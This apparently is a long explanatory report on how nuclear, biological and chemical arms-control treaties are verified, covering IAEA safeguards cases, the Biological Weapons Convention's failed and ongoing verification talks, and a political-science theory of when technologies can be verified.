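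To look for routes by which plutonium could leave the plant, inspectors compared the pipes and walls with the declared design before radiation made many areas inaccessible. They made a three-dimensional record with a laser scanner so that later teams could look for changes. They could not check every safeguards-related feature, so they chose which to examine by importance. A laboratory on the site avoids the delay of sending samples to Austria, but the IAEA shares it with the operator, and Kuperman and colleagues warn that this creates an opportunity for tampering.

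No one has found a good way to express the combined value of these measures as a probability, so it is hard to say how far they make up for the 263 kg. An accident at the Thorp reprocessing plant in north-west England shows how the accounts perform in practice. A pipe there leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, or nearly 24 significant quantities. The plant's accountants were the first to notice a problem, in March 2005, about eight months after the leak began. Four years earlier, the operator and European inspectors had described near-real-time accountancy at Thorp as "fully operational". Nobody was trying to hide this loss, whereas a state diverting plutonium would.

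At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, there was a long dispute over material that had probably never left. By 1994 about 69 kg was unaccounted for, and the operator believed that it was stuck inside the equipment. Inspectors could measure it there only with an uncertainty of about 15 per cent, or 10 kg, so they could not rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb, which the IAEA aimed to detect within one month. They asked the operator to cut open the equipment, but it resisted until an American campaign group made the discrepancy public. Cleaning and replacing the equipment cost $100 million, and in November 1996 the operator announced that less than 10 kg remained unexplained.

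### Iraq: the buildings next door

Iraq joined the NPT and declared a civilian research programme, which the IAEA inspected. Routine safeguards did not uncover Iraq's large secret effort to enrich uranium for weapons, although part of it was close to the buildings that inspectors visited. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere without refusal. In June 1991 a team photographed trucks carrying away calutrons, large electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

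Inspectors also learned that Iraq had secretly irradiated its own undeclared uranium in a declared reactor and extracted about 3 g of plutonium. It had extracted about 2 g more from declared fuel, which it did not have to report. The total of 5 g is less than a thousandth of a significant quantity, so even perfect accounts at this reactor would have given little idea of the size of the hidden programme.

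The failure came partly from habit. Roger Richter, a former IAEA inspector, told the US Senate in 1981 that inspectors had to prepare themselves to "ignore the many signs that may indicate the presence of clandestine activities" near an inspected reactor. The IAEA already had the power to request a "special inspection" of a suspicious site, but before the war it had never carried one out at an undeclared location. Its member governments had not encouraged it to look for such places, and some objected to more intrusive checks. The IAEA also allocated inspections according to the amount of nuclear material, so much of its effort went to Japan, Germany and Canada.

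### North Korea: a clock in the plutonium

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in 1992, six years after it ratified the NPT. The country declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 g. Inspectors took samples at its Yongbyon nuclear complex, and their chemistry did not match this account.

Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14 years. Reprocessing separates the plutonium from the americium, which then starts to build up again. About 5 per cent of the plutonium-241 has turned into americium one year after separation, and about 13 per cent after three years. Chemists can therefore use the ratio of the two to estimate when a sample was separated. The samples from Yongbyon indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times.

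The IAEA's evidence proved that North Korea's declaration was incomplete, but not how much plutonium was missing from it. Waste from earlier reprocessing might have helped the agency work out the amount. Member states gave the IAEA intelligence, including satellite photographs, that pointed to two undeclared waste sites. The agency requested a special inspection of both, and North Korea refused. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, though it later suspended its withdrawal.

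In this case the inspectors detected a false declaration, using samples that American officials almost certainly could not have collected themselves. But they could not force access to the next site they wanted to inspect. The IAEA can report a refusal to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force.

### South Africa: checking a programme that had ended

South Africa made highly enriched uranium for weapons at a plant outside safeguards, which was legal because the country had not joined the NPT. It joined in July 1991 and gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material, but did not mention that it had made bombs. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining.

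The IAEA now had to check that nothing remained from a programme it had never seen. Inspectors compared the stock of highly enriched uranium with the enrichment plant's operating records and the weapons programme's records. They also visited former weapons facilities, and South Africa let them see sites beyond those its agreement required. The inspectors found the declared stock consistent with what the plant could have produced.

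Such a check cannot be exact. Suppose records imply that a plant made 1,000 kg of highly enriched uranium over its lifetime, with an uncertainty of 3 per cent. That is 30 kg, more than a significant quantity, so the calculation could miss enough uranium for a bomb. Confidence therefore depended on how well many records agreed with one another, and on the government wanting inspectors to believe it. A hostile government could have destroyed the records or refused the visits. The treaty banning nuclear weapons in Africa, opened for signature in 1996, drew on this experience. It requires members to declare any nuclear explosives they made before joining and to let the IAEA verify their destruction.

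### Looking beyond the declared sites

The Office of Technology Assessment observed that India, Israel, Pakistan, Iraq and South Africa had all produced their weapons material at undeclared facilities, although only Iraq was breaking the NPT by doing so. This is partly a result of successful safeguards. Accounting, seals and cameras make it risky to take material from an inspected plant, even if they cannot detect every loss, so a government that wants a bomb has reason to build a separate plant. A secret plant has no accounts for inspectors to check, so they need other evidence to find it, such as traces of its work, records of its purchases, or a tip.

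In 1993 the IAEA began Programme 93+2, a reform aimed at checking whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. The agency could make some of the changes under its existing agreements, but others needed new legal powers. To provide these, its board approved the Additional Protocol in May 1997, a model agreement that each state can choose whether to accept.

A state that accepts the protocol has to declare nuclear material and much else, such as uranium mines, research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, factories that make parts for enrichment machines, and exports of specialised equipment. This gives inspectors more chances to notice inconsistencies. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general during the Iraqi crisis, said that with data on Iraq's nuclear imports, the agency would probably have asked for explanations and visits.

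The protocol also lets inspectors ask to see any building on a declared nuclear site, normally with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already on the site for an inspection. They can also visit other locations to resolve a question or inconsistency. The host country can still protect commercial and military secrets through managed access. Even a country under no suspicion may want such protection. In 2004 Brazil hid much of an enrichment plant behind walls and covers to protect its industrial secrets, and reached an agreement with the IAEA later that year.

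Inspectors can take environmental samples, usually by wiping surfaces with a cloth. Nuclear work releases microscopic particles that are hard to clean away completely, and a laboratory can measure the mix of isotopes in each one. If a plant has declared that it enriches uranium only to 4 per cent, a particle enriched to 60 per cent needs an explanation. It may have come from a secret process or arrived on second-hand equipment, so a sample can contradict a declaration without showing what happened. Inspectors also have to take the sample near the activity, so they still need a reason to visit the right building.

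Analysts at the IAEA's headquarters look for signs of hidden nuclear programmes by comparing states' declarations with scientific papers, trade data, commercial satellite photographs and intelligence from member states. When the agency's board discussed the use of intelligence in 1992, some governments disliked it because it could let one state direct inspectors at another. The board reaffirmed the agency's right to use outside information but did not explicitly mention foreign intelligence.

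Analysts also work out every plausible route by which a state could obtain a significant quantity. One route would be to take used fuel from a declared reactor, reprocess it secretly at a declared plant, and turn the plutonium into metal somewhere undeclared. The agency then plans its inspections to cover the steps on each route. Once it finds no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activity anywhere in the country, it can draw what it calls the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful use.

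A state with this status may receive fewer inspections at its declared plants, on the reasoning that stolen material is of little use without a hidden plant to process it. Kuperman and colleagues object that this assumes both that the IAEA can find every hidden plant and that a state could not send the material abroad for processing. According to Lyman, the agency's head of safeguards conceded that the protocol's powers were not enough to guarantee that it would find every hidden plant. The objection is strongest for plants that handle separated plutonium, because a state would need only weeks and a fairly small workshop after the theft. It is weaker for low-enriched uranium, which would still need an enrichment plant.

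### How far the system reaches

By 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, and 144 of them also had additional protocols, according to the IAEA. In 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. According to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, 47 states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no additional protocol at the end of 2024, and four had neither.

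Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reported that 75 states received the broader conclusion for that year. For another 61, the agency concluded only that declared material had remained in peaceful use. Japan has received the broader conclusion every year since 2004, as its Permanent Mission in Vienna told the IAEA's board in June 2026. Japan's largest plant could lose a bomb's worth of plutonium with little effect on its annual balance, so this conclusion depends heavily on finding no sign of a weapons programme elsewhere in the country.

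A country's accounts of its nuclear material are useful only while inspectors can check them. The European Union said in 2026 that the IAEA could draw no conclusion for 2025 about nuclear material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities.

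## Why does the biological weapons ban have no inspectors?

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons, and nearly 190 states have joined it. Yet it has no counterpart to the IAEA. The treaty does not require members to declare their laboratories, and it gives nobody the right to inspect them. Its only permanent staff work in a small Geneva office, the Implementation Support Unit, which SIPRI describes as administrative support. The unit had three posts from 2006 and gained a fourth in 2023.

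### What the treaty forbids

Article I forbids members ever to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It also forbids weapons and equipment designed to deliver them. Because legality depends on purpose, a hundred litres of anthrax culture may be legal in a vaccine plant and illegal in a weapons plant. The treaty has no list of germs or table of quantities. This wording covers organisms that nobody had imagined in 1972, but inspectors could not check compliance by counting, as American inspectors did with Soviet SS-20 missiles.

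The negotiators left out verification because neither superpower insisted on it. President Richard Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, after advisers told him that such weapons were unreliable and that nuclear weapons would deter a biological attack. The Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspectors on its territory. The United States accepted a ban it could not verify because it thought it was giving up very little. The treaty gave members nine months to destroy their stocks or convert them to peaceful use, but gave no one the right to observe the process.

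A member that suspects another of cheating has two options, one of which is to ask for consultations under Article V. Cuba did so in 1997, accusing the United States of dropping a crop pest from an aircraft, and the members who met could not reach a conclusion. Russia did so in 2022 over American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, according to Richard Guthrie's CBW Events. That meeting also ended without a conclusion.

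Under Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention, a member can complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. Russia is the only state that has done so. In November 2022 Russia and China voted for an investigation, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation, including one of itself.

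### Reports that nobody checks

In 1986 the members agreed to exchange yearly reports, called confidence-building measures. In a 2025 briefing transcribed by the United Nations, officials recalled that the aim was to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". States report their high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants, unusual disease outbreaks and any past weapons programmes.

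The treaty does not require these reports, and members still disagree about whether they are obliged to send them or only encouraged to. According to *BWC confidence building measures*, no more than half of the members sent them in any year until 2021. The same paper notes that nobody is formally responsible for summarising or combining the reports. Members therefore risk little by sending a false report. The Soviet Union began sending reports in 1987 but did not mention that it was running the largest biological weapons programme in history.

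### The Soviet programme and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official custodians. In the early 1970s, at about the time it signed, its leaders decided to expand their biological weapons work. Much of that work went to Biopreparat, an organisation set up in 1974 that looked like a civilian drug and vaccine business. Its institutes did make medicines, which gave them a reason to own fermenters and recruit microbiologists. By later estimates, the whole programme, including the army's own laboratories, employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, who ran Biopreparat's plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, later said the plant could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in ten months of wartime production.

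The outside world got one big clue in April 1979, when people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax. American intelligence had emigrants' accounts and satellite photographs of a military compound in the city, and in March 1980 the US government publicly asked for an explanation. Soviet officials replied that people had eaten contaminated meat. This was possible, because anthrax infects livestock in the region and people can catch it from meat. Soviet doctors repeated this account in the United States in 1988, and some American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible.

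After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team that visited the city and interviewed the victims' families. At least 66 people had died. The team plotted where the victims had been in the daytime on Monday 2 April, and most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the compound. Sheep and cattle had died along the same line, up to about 50 kilometres away. Weather records show that the wind blew from the north that day. Local pathologists had kept tissue samples hidden from the security services, and these pointed to inhaled spores. Contaminated meat could not explain why the deaths fell along a straight line downwind of an army base.

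This evidence proved where the anthrax had come from but revealed little about the size of the programme. The team estimated that the compound had released between a few milligrams and about a gram of spores. Either a laboratory testing vaccines or a factory making anthrax by the tonne might hold that much. Nothing in the outbreak pointed to Biopreparat or to the plant in Kazakhstan. Even this limited finding took 13 years and a change of government. An inspection team with the right to visit in April 1979 could have examined patients and mapped the cases within weeks.

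The rest came from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Alibek, by then Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992.

### Visits without agreed rules

Pasechnik's account persuaded the American and British governments to press Moscow in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat institutes. Their hosts described all the work as defensive research. At Vector, an institute in Siberia, an employee told the British inspector David Kelly that staff were working with smallpox virus, which international rules confined to two laboratories elsewhere. A Soviet team visited American sites in return that December. Alibek, who was on the team, later wrote that he saw no sign of a weapons programme, but that his superiors reported the opposite.

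President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak and ordered an end to offensive work. That September, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to let one another visit any non-military biological site at any time. Visits to military sites would follow once the three countries had agreed on rules.

American and British teams visited Russian plants in late 1993 and early 1994, and Russian teams then visited commercial sites in the United States and Britain, including a Pfizer site. American drug companies, which had never run weapons programmes, did not want foreign officials in their plants. Russian officials argued that what they had seen at the Western commercial sites was as suspicious as anything in Russia, and they would not open their military laboratories without equivalent access in the West. The three governments never agreed on what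 a visit to a military site would involve, and the visits had stopped by the mid-1990s. Western inspectors did not get into the Russian army's main biological sites at Sverdlovsk, Kirov and Sergiev Posad.

The agreement gave each side access but did not settle what the visitors were supposed to find out. The INF Treaty, by contrast, specified the length of a missile stage to the centimetre. In the biological visits, a large fermenter could count as proof of guilt or as ordinary equipment, and the three governments had no agreed test or neutral body to decide which it was.

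### Iraq: seventeen tonnes of food for bacteria

Iraq shows what inspectors can do with stronger powers. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, when the Gulf War ceasefire terms required it to. The Security Council also created an inspection body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), to find and destroy Iraq's chemical, biological and long-range missile programmes. Iraq could not freely sell its oil until it complied.

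Iraq admitted only to a small research effort, which it called defensive. Inspectors visited a remote site called Al Hakam in 1991, and Iraqi officials said it produced protein for animal feed. The guards and widely spaced buildings seemed excessive for that purpose, but the equipment fitted the officials' account, and the inspectors had no proof that it was false.

The breakthrough came from purchase records. Bacteria grow in a nutrient mixture, the growth medium, which hospitals use in small amounts to identify infections. With help from governments' intelligence services, UNSCOM traced Iraq's orders to foreign suppliers and drew up an account much like the IAEA's material balance:

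| Growth medium | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Imported, mostly in 1988 | 39 tonnes |
| Found or explained | 22 tonnes |
| Unaccounted for | 17 tonnes |
| Needed by Iraq's hospitals in a year | under 0.2 tonnes |

The 17 tonnes of missing medium alone would have supplied the country's hospitals for more than 80 years. It had also arrived in drums of 25 kilograms or more, while hospitals usually buy bottles of a kilogram or less because medium spoils once opened. Iraqi officials said that the health ministry had over-ordered and that rioters had destroyed some of the stock after the war, but inspectors concluded that some of the supporting documents were forged. The inspectors were alarmed because, assuming 30 grams of medium per litre, 17 tonnes would make more than 500,000 litres of bacterial culture.

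UNSCOM reported the gap to the Security Council in the spring of 1995. On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin at Al Hakam, but denied putting them into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted to filling about 190 bombs and missile warheads. UNSCOM blew up Al Hakam in 1996.

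The defector helped, but the accounts had already forced the main admission. Inspectors could question anyone, foreign companies opened their sales records, and sanctions put pressure on the country to cooperate. Few of these conditions would exist in a country that had not just lost a war.

The accounts were much better evidence that Iraq had made weapons than that it still had them. Iraq said it had destroyed its agent in 1991, but it had kept few records, and inspectors calculated that the 17 tonnes of unexplained medium could have yielded far more agent than Iraq had declared. American and British leaders cited the discrepancy in 2003 as part of their case for invading. After the invasion, an American-led search team found no stockpile and concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed its agent in the early 1990s.

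### From 21 measures to a draft protocol

By 1991 members suspected both the Soviet Union and Iraq, and they asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study whether anyone could verify the treaty. It met in 1992 and 1993 under the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth and examined 21 possible measures:

| Away from the site (12) | At the site (9) |
|---|---|
| Monitoring scientific publications, laws, and data on trade and production; sharing information | Exchange visits |
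| Declarations and notifications | Interviews, visual inspection and checks for key equipment |
| Observation by satellite, aircraft and ground sensors | Auditing, sampling and medical examinations |
| Sampling, observation and auditing outside a facility | Continuous monitoring by instruments or by resident staff |

The experts assessed how much each measure would reveal, whether it could distinguish forbidden work from permitted work, how much money it would cost, and what secrets it would expose. They concluded that no single measure was sufficient and that combinations would be more useful. For example, sampling might find anthrax at a vaccine plant, where it could be legitimate, but production records and interviews could show whether the plant was making more than its vaccines needed.

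A special conference in 1994 created the Ad Hoc Group, open to all members, to negotiate a legally binding protocol. It met from 1995 to 2001, again under Tóth. By March 1997 its papers included a proposal to require each member to submit an initial declaration (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1997). Members argued over how far to limit export controls. Russia also wanted agreed lists of germs and threshold quantities, but other states feared these would weaken the ban on holding any germ for a hostile purpose.

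In the spring of 2001 Tóth issued a compromise text of about 200 pages. Members would have to declare their biodefence work, highest-containment laboratories, vaccine plants and certain other facilities. A new international organisation would make short visits to randomly chosen declared facilities, with about two weeks' notice, and the host would control access inside. If a declaration was unclear, the organisation could ask for clarification and perhaps a visit. A member could also request an investigation of a suspicious outbreak or facility, and a council of member states would decide whether to approve it.

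### Why the United States said no

In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol and told the group that redrafting could not fix it. Washington's central objection was that the protocol would not catch cheats. A state could make weapons at a site it had not declared, or sterilise a fermenter before the visitors arrived. Washington argued that visits would still put honest states at risk. A visitor might learn how American biodefence worked or take a company's trade secrets, and a single swab could pick up a valuable production strain. American officials also worried that other members would use the protocol to attack export controls on biological equipment.

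Supporters of the protocol replied that it did not need to catch every violation. Declarations and visits would force a cheating state to keep up a false story for years in front of scientists who could ask questions. Britain and other countries had run practice visits to working plants and found that managed access could protect commercial secrets. Some supporters added that the United States was criticizing the text as weak after pressing for weaker provisions on declarations and visits.

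The known cases support parts of both arguments. Biopreparat and Al Hakam both operated behind civilian activities, so a duty to declare those activities and accept regular visits would have given outsiders a reason to ask questions. But inspectors with far greater powers than the protocol offered visited Al Hakam in 1991 and failed to disprove its cover story. Trade data later disproved it, and the protocol's visits, made with notice and limited access, would probably not have done so alone.

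The American position drew more criticism in September 2001, when press reports revealed secret biodefence projects. In one, the Pentagon had built a small plant from commercially available equipment and used a harmless substitute to test how easily terrorists could make anthrax. The United States had not mentioned the plant in its yearly reports. American officials considered the work lawful, and it may well have been, but another state that found such a plant would have had reason for alarm.

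When the United States withdrew its support, only the other members' habit of deciding by consensus required them to stop negotiating. According to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), several delegates wanted the Ad Hoc Group to go on, and it could have done so without the consensus rule. In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the treaty's five-yearly Review Conference adjourned for a year. When it resumed, the members agreed only to annual discussions. They have never formally cancelled the group's mandate.

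### Another attempt, and another veto

The members took 21 years to put verification back on the agenda. The 2022 Review Conference created a Working Group to recommend ways to strengthen the treaty, including "possible legally-binding measures". The conference gave the group 15 meeting days a year from 2023 to 2026, urged it to finish by the end of 2025, and required it to decide by consensus.

The group's agenda covers more than verification. Many developing countries want help with laboratories and vaccines, which Article X of the treaty promises, and some also want limits on sanctions and refused export licences. Diplomats therefore paired two proposed bodies, one for cooperation and one to review scientific advances. In December 2024 most members were ready to approve both early at a special conference. Russia blocked this on the session's second-last evening by insisting on its own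 reading of the mandate, according to CBW Events' *Fifth Session closure* (2024). The rules allow members to vote, but they never have, partly because each fears being outvoted later.

The group met again in December 2025 to adopt its final report. On the third day it spent six hours getting through about a page and a half of a 29-page draft. Russia spoke more often than any other delegation, and CBW Events' *'Slow, slow, park, park, slow'* (2025) leaves open whether Russia was improving the text or using up time. Iran repeatedly reopened points on which it had no support. When the session closed on 12 December, delegates had agreed on about half the text.

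The annual meeting of all members opened three days later and closed the same day. Russia objected to the rules on how observers could take part, as it had in the previous two years. The chair suspended the session for consultations, which were planned for 20 minutes but lasted 90, and then announced that the meeting would be purely procedural. The BWC's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that members could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure. At a side event that day, American officials presented President Trump's proposal for AI verification.

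### What the 93.5 per cent means

Progress was faster in 2026. Delegates had agreed about 75 per cent of the text by the end of the February session. On 21 August, the last day of the next session, the chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, put the figure at 93.5 per cent. That figure includes both wording accepted in formal session (marked green in the draft) and wording agreed only in informal talks (marked yellow).

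It overstates how close they are to agreement. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), even green text is conditional, because no state has to stand by any part of the report if the whole report fails. On the first morning in August, delegations declined to turn some yellow paragraphs green, although diplomats had accepted them in the informal talks. Members also still disagree about some of the hardest issues, including whether the new bodies must decide everything by consensus, how much power the annual meeting should have, and what to write about sanctions and export controls. In a United Nations transcript of the closing session, Meyer compares the task to climbing the Himalaya, where the last steps are the problem.

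On verification, the report would not create inspectors. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), from that October, proposes another group, open to all members, to develop "concrete compliance and verification measures". It would consider:

- compulsory declarations
- checks on site and from a distance
- ways to investigate accusations quickly
- a possible new agency

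The October draft suggested 20 meeting days a year and a report to the Review Conference after next, which members expect in 2032, unless they called a special conference sooner. It would also increase the Implementation Support Unit's staff to seven. By the end of August, delegates had agreed on almost the whole list of topics for the follow-on group, after a compromise that borrowed language from Article I.

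The treaty's members have argued longest over whether verification must be legally binding. Some want every measure to bind every member. Others would accept a mix of binding and voluntary measures, possibly including voluntary visits. Voluntary measures could begin sooner, but the states that cause most concern could decline them. A binding agreement would cover those states only if they ratified it, and would probably take years to negotiate. In August the United States questioned the phrase "legally-binding", 25 years after it rejected the binding protocol.

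Iran and Russia have raised the main objections in recent sessions. CBW Events (2025) reports that Iran has long disagreed over substance, but argues that Russia is using procedure to prevent discussion. A week before the August session, ministers from the two countries agreed to cooperate more closely in international forums, including this treaty.

The Working Group's five-day final session opens in Geneva on 7 December 2026. The annual meeting follows on 14 to 16 December and is due to set dates for the 2027 Review Conference, which will decide what to do with any report. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie, in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), doubts that many governments would then pay for four more years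 of talks. Some delegates have begun to discuss moving the work to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. Investigators under that treaty would look into alleged attacks, so a state could still develop and stockpile germ weapons without giving inspectors a reason to visit.

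## What makes a weapon or technology verifiable?

When the United States rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, it objected both that visits would reveal too much and that they would catch too little. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this tension is the main obstacle to arms control. A state could dispel its rival's fear of cheating by letting the rival look everywhere, so that fear alone does not explain why agreements fail. States refuse such access because inspectors would also learn things unrelated to the treaty, such as how to attack the base they are visiting.

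### Enough access, but not too much

Let t be the chance that a state catches its rival cheating. Opening more sites to inspectors raises t. An agreement has to meet two conditions:

t ≥ L, where L is the lowest chance of detection that deters cheating

t ≤ U, where U is the highest chance of detection at which the inspecting state would still rather keep the agreement than exploit what its inspectors have learned

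If L is greater than U, no level of access will work. In the earlier example, with 10 units to gain from undetected cheating and 30 to lose, L is 0.25. Suppose the agreement is worth 20 units to the rival, and the secrets its inspectors learn would be worth 50 × t units in an attack. The rival keeps the agreement as long as 50 × t is no more than 20, so U is 0.4, and any access that gives a detection chance between 25 and 40 per cent will work. If the secrets were worth 100 × t, U would fall to 0.2, below L, and inspectors with enough access to deter cheating would learn enough to give their own government a reason to attack.

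A treaty needs more monitoring when a state could arm quickly or when a few hidden weapons would matter a great deal. A limit of zero nuclear weapons therefore needs more than a limit of a hundred. States will accept less monitoring when inspectors would have to go near secrets. A ban on producing plutonium would send inspectors to a few large plants, but a ban on assembling bombs could send them to many military bases. If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, some agreement would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. This is why a device that shows an inspector only a green or red light is so valuable.

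Sometimes a state's own intelligence already brings t up to L, so the agreement needs no inspectors. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships without any inspections, because shipyards took years to build them in plain view. The same governments also discussed limits on armies and air forces, but those limits would have needed inspectors because a factory could switch from making airliners to making bombers. Britain refused to accept inspectors. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and its navy minister feared that visitors would discover the "bareness of the cupboard".

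The INF Treaty fell inside the range only after negotiators changed the terms. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept such inspections at its own plants. In the second round it proposed the arrangement later used at Votkinsk, which monitored a single factory with a sensor that did not reveal the design of permitted missiles. Meanwhile, Soviet political leaders decided that their generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Both changes raised U, and the narrower access still gave a high enough chance of detection.

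Coe and Vaynman put Iraq between 1990 and 2003 outside the range. Because Iraq had hidden weapons programmes before, Washington wanted very thorough inspections, including of Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting him. The United States was helping his opponents plan coups at the time, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss the danger to the regime of accepting the inspectors' latest request. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites like the palaces and the Special Security Office. American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

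The end of the Iraqi case fits the model less well. In December 2002, under threat of invasion, Iraq let inspectors into a presidential palace, and the United States invaded three months later. Perhaps Washington no longer wanted an agreement on any terms. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before the monitoring problem can be solved. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), adds domestic politics to the explanation, arguing that uncertainty from changes of leader or social unrest can make rivals more willing to agree. So the two inequalities show when monitoring rules out an agreement, but meeting them does not guarantee one.

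### Two properties of a technology

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) identifies two properties of a technology that affect how narrow the range is. The first is distinguishability, or how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the technology looks like, how it is made, where it is kept, and how fast it could be converted. Low distinguishability raises L. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors of a widely used technology see more unrelated secrets, which lowers U.

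| Technology | Distinguishing military from civilian use | Integration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silo missiles, since about 1970 | Easy | Low | Limits that satellites could check |
| Enriched uranium | Hard | Low | Inspection by the IAEA |
| Chemicals | Hard | Low in armed forces, high in the economy | Ban with inspectors |
| Biotechnology, since 1953 | Hard | Low in armed forces, high in the economy | Ban without inspectors |
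| AI chips | Hard | High | No agreement |

A technology whose military use is hard to recognise can still be verified if inspections reveal few other secrets. The same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, so satellite photographs are not enough. But a visitor to the plant learns very little about the country's tanks and aircraft, so states accepted intrusive inspections. Warships and combat aircraft are easy to recognise, but inspecting them could reveal many other secrets, so states relied on their own intelligence or admitted inspectors only to agreed places.

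Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapons technologies, some in more than one period, for a total of 29 cases. By their own assessment, 23 cases strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. This probably overstates the support, because they coded both the technologies and the outcomes. They also count the absence of any treaty on motor vehicles as strong support, although governments may not have wanted one.

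Even the missile case is disputed. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but had agreed on limits by 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe argue that missiles had become easier to tell apart from space rockets. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites, so a photograph could show a rocket without revealing its purpose. By the end of the decade the missiles were in silos, and American intelligence analysts could easily distinguish them from space rockets in a 1971 estimate. Satellites and rockets changed over the same years, so it is unclear from this case which change mattered more.

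### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Chemical weapons are the hardest test of the theory because their ingredients come from one of the world's largest industries. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned them since 1997, has inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

Like the biological ban, the convention defines a weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical that a state holds for use as a weapon is illegal. Unlike the biological ban, it also has lists, called schedules, which determine what plants must declare and when inspectors may visit:

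| Category | Example | Declare above, per year | Routine inspection above, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: almost no peaceful use | Sarin, mustard gas | 100 g in most cases | All declared sites |
| Schedule 2: limited industrial use | Thiodiglycol, for inks or mustard gas | 1 tonne for most | 10 tonnes for most |
| Schedule 3: large-scale industrial use | Phosgene, for plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
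| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals, for research, medicine or protection. Declaration thresholds exempt small users, so inspectors can concentrate on plants that could supply an army. Chlorine is on none of the schedules because so many industries use it, but a state that fills a bomb with chlorine still breaks the treaty.

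On a routine visit, inspectors compare the plant with its declaration and check that it is not making Schedule 1 chemicals. They tour the production area, read records and may take samples. A Schedule 2 site gets 48 hours' notice and a visit of up to four days, while a Schedule 3 site gets five days' notice and a visit of one day. The instrument that analyses the samples can run in a mode that reports only matches with a library of relevant chemicals, so a company can prove that a tank contains no nerve agent without revealing the recipe for its product.

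Under managed access, the host can also lock papers and equipment in safes and cover sensitive machinery, according to Vaynman and Volpe. Britain's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, 2026) welcomes a plan to return to 241 industry inspections in 2027. About 5,000 sites are open to inspection, so inspectors would visit the average site about once every twenty years, though they visit sites handling the most dangerous chemicals more often.

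Any member can demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, declared or not. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives, and then has up to 108 hours to let it into the site. No member has ever used this power. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources, and would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states do not request challenge inspections when a great power protects the suspected violator.

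### Destroyed stockpiles and hidden ones

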